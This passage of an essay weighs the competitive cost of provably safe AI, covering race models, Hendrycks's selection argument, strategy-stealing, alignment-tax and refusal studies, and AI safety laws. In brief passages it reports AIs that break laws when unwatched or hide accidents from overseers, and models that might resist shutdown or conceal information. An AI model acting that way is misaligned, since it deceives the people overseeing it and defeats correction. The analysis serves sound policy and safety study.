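- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team has capability c and takes a level of precautions s. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the s that is best for it, given what the others choose.

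If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε, which gains it sε because winning is worth s. But its AI is also riskier in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would do twice as well if they agreed on total safety, but each would then be tempted to cheat.

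If each team knows only its own capability, c, its best choice is to set its precautions, s, to half of c. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its precautions average 1/3 and the risk is 67%. If each team also knows the other's capability, the leader's precautions can be no greater than its lead, because otherwise the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of success. The average lead is 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

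The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding more teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

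The model doesn't include proof, but a team that insists on proof resembles one that fixes s at 1. Suppose that in the table's first case, where neither team knows either team's capability, one team publicly commits to total safety and its rival believes it. The rival then has less need to cut corners, so its best choice of s rises to about 0.82, and it wins two-thirds of the time. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and even the careful team's expected payoff rises, from 0.25 to 0.33.

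With two rivals, the commitment helps much less. The rivals still race each other, each choosing precautions of about 0.48. The risk falls only from 67% to 50%, and the careful team wins about 4% of the time. Its payoff drops from 0.11 to 0.04, so it would regret the commitment.

Anthropic's experience resembles the case with several rivals. Its safety policy used to list the protections it would need at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it didn't have them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company replaced that policy in February, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Anthropic, 2026). One of its executives said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases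 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company now lists separately what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The old policy never required a mathematical proof of friendliness. If a safety-conscious developer could not keep that much weaker promise on its own, it probably would not wait for a proof while others went ahead.

### Selection after release

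A provable design could be finished first and still lose, because AI systems go on competing after release. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that this competition meets the three conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expected this process to eliminate scruples. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of an AI told "never break the law", and a few more. It may rarely use the extra options, but they give it an advantage when it does. A rule against acting without a proof also removes options. Hendrycks pointed out that developers had already given up a good deal of mathematical certainty for performance when they moved from programs like Deep Blue to deep learning.

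Even a small advantage can let one design displace another if selection continues for long enough. Suppose that 1% of van planners will break traffic laws when nobody is looking, and that this makes them spread 1% faster per generation. They would become the majority after about 460 generations, which takes 38 years if a generation lasts a month and 15 months if it lasts a day. Hendrycks stressed that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years.

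Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders can make animals compete fiercely to be the most docile. AI developers also choose what to copy, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and redesign things from scratch, which weakens the comparison with natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

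Their reply doesn't address Omohundro's separate argument that staying alive is useful for almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that people select AI for usefulness, and concludes that the main danger is chatbots flattering people by confirming their unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks had similarly argued that looking useful can help a product spread as much as being useful.

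I think domestication is the better comparison for now, but breeders can select only for traits they can observe. The owner of the vans can choose the planner with the fewest reported accidents, which may be the one best at hiding them. A proof could be a commercial advantage here. If insurers charged less for a planner with a guarantee, competition would favour provable planners over slightly faster ones.

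### Good goals without a handicap

Hendrycks's argument is about limits on what an AI will do to reach its goal, and an AI with a good goal doesn't necessarily have more of these limits than any other. Carl Shulman gave an extreme example in 2012 of two civilisations spreading through space, one of which wants to fill it with happy lives while the other only wants to spread.

The first civilisation can spread at full speed and create the happy lives later. Shulman guessed that the instructions for creating them might take up a billionth of a space probe's storage and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the other civilisation's probes had travelled 10 billion light-years, the first civilisation's would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. The gap could not keep growing for ever, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

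In 2019 Christiano gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to a more general version of this idea. It holds that for any strategy an unfriendly AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. If unfriendly AIs started with 1% of the world's resources, people could then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail:

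- People may not know how to make AI friendly, so they can't use a smarter AI for their own ends. Christiano considered this the most important.
- Human values may drift over the generations.
- Other things that people create, such as organisations, may also develop goals of their own.
- People are fragile, so an enemy can threaten them with a plague.
- An enemy can manipulate the people whose wishes a friendly AI follows.
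- Some goals may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Some goals give their holders an advantage in bargaining.
- Reckless groups may gain by taking risks that others refuse.
- Groups with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
- Agents may behave strangely if they suspect that they are in a simulation.
- People also care about things other than long-run influence. If they invest a tenth of their 99% in it and the AIs invest all of their 1%, the AIs make about 9% of the total investment.

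Most of the competitive disadvantage described in the sceptical argument comes from requiring proof. Some of it does come from friendliness, since an AI that cares about people has to keep them alive, but this doesn't make the AI worse at planning. A friendly AI without a proof can copy a rival's untested shortcut if it looks promising, while a provable design has to wait until somebody proves that the shortcut is safe.

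Corrigibility may put a provable design at a further disadvantage. One commenter objected that an AI that respects people's current wishes will also carry out their mistakes, while an unfriendly rival plans without those mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI should follow what people would want on reflection, including their wish to stay in control. That would make the AI more competitive but its specification much harder to write.

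A team could try to delay the proof, as Shulman's civilisation delays its happy lives. It would first build a heuristic AI and then have that AI design a provable successor, as a commenter on Fox and Sotala's essay suggested. But the heuristic AI would have to keep its goals until the successor was ready, and Yudkowsky wanted proof because he doubted that a heuristic AI would keep them.

### Sharing the cost of proof

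A proof can cost less per system when many systems share it. Suppose it costs £10 million to write a specification, a model of the roads and a verified checker, and £10,000 to connect each planner to them. A single planner would cost £10.01 million, but 1,000 planners would cost £20,000 each. The owner can also replace the network that suggests routes without paying for a new proof, because the proof is about the checker.

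A proof about a particular network is harder to reuse, because retraining changes the network. Reuse also doesn't recover the value of good plans that the checker rejects. And if the first powerful AI determines the outcome, as in the race model, reuse saves work only on later systems, too late to affect that outcome.

### When a small gap becomes a large one

How much a delay matters depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose that a provable design is always six months behind its rival, and that capability is a single number that doubles at a steady rate:

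| Time to double | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

If capabilities grow slowly, a rival with a six-month lead has only a slightly better product. Customers may prefer the safer one, and a government has time to act if the rival's system does something alarming. If capabilities grow quickly, the same lead could let the rival take over the market or gain power beyond it.

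The gap widens if proof slows each improvement instead of causing a fixed delay. If the provable design improves at 90% of its rival's rate, the rival is 1.4 times as capable after its own capability has doubled five times, and about 4,100 times as capable after 120 doublings.

Yudkowsky's case for proof was strongest if an AI rewrote itself a huge number of times very quickly, but that is also when a delay is most damaging. Fast growth would help a careful team that was already ahead only if the team could finish its proofs without losing the lead.

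### What safety training costs today

Researchers have measured the cost of making models safer, which they call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = general score before safety training − general score after it.

If a model's score on a set of general tests drops from 80 to 77, the tax is 3 points. The paper also proposes reducing the tax by limiting each safety update to changes that should leave general ability roughly the same.

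Some studies have found a clear loss of ability after alignment training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety data, and the set that made it safer also did more damage to its abilities.

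Other results are more encouraging. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic texts to a model's original training data improved its alignment, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The paper also notes that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is cheap and easy to add to their existing work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

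Refusals are one competitive disadvantage of safer models. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares how often models refuse sensitive and harmless questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. The gap did not vary significantly with model size, but in two model families it grew with each further stage of training. This suggests that the disadvantage depends on training methods, which developers can change.

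All of these figures are for safety training without proof. They and the commercial success of reasonably well-behaved models support the view that such models can compete. Provability may reduce performance much more. The provable image-recognition networks lost 9 to 20 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photos. There is no comparable figure for large language models, because nobody has made one provable.

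No leading developer has released a frontier model with a formal guarantee of its behaviour. Anthropic warns investors in its draft share prospectus that its models could "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information", according to a Reuters report cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

### Leads, agreements and laws

A slower design can still win if something protects it, such as a lead over its rivals. In the race model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a level of precaution equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Total safety therefore requires a lead of 1 at full enmity, but only 0.5 at half that enmity.

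An agreement or law that holds every team to the same standard removes the disadvantage. Hendrycks, too, thought that unprecedented global coordination could stop natural selection from shaping AI. But enforcing such rules is hard. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, quotes an exchange in which the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that law and computer security were more useful subjects than friendliness. A commenter replied that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong. Laws on AI would therefore work best if they applied to developers, before any system was powerful enough to resist.

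A common standard has some support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a controlled slowdown of AI development in 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. In September six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary, nonbinding joint commitment at the White House. ARIA's programme director thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

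The main American laws and bills rely on disclosure, testing and the power to stop a dangerous model:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* sets out.
- Anthropic's draft federal bill would require testing and regular outside reviews. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a judge could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people.
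- The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

None of these measures, as described, would require a mathematical proof of safety. Amodei draws a comparison with aeroplanes. He wants frontier models to pass technical tests and audits, with the government able to block any that fail, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Such rules would narrow the gap between careful and careless developers, but a company that went on to prove its system safe would still pay the extra cost alone.

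The most restrictive proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. The United States would seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

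The new regulator could in principle demand proofs for systems below the threshold, and a pause would give people time to write them. But the ban depends on what a system can do, so it would stop a team with a provably friendly superintelligence as well as its competitors.
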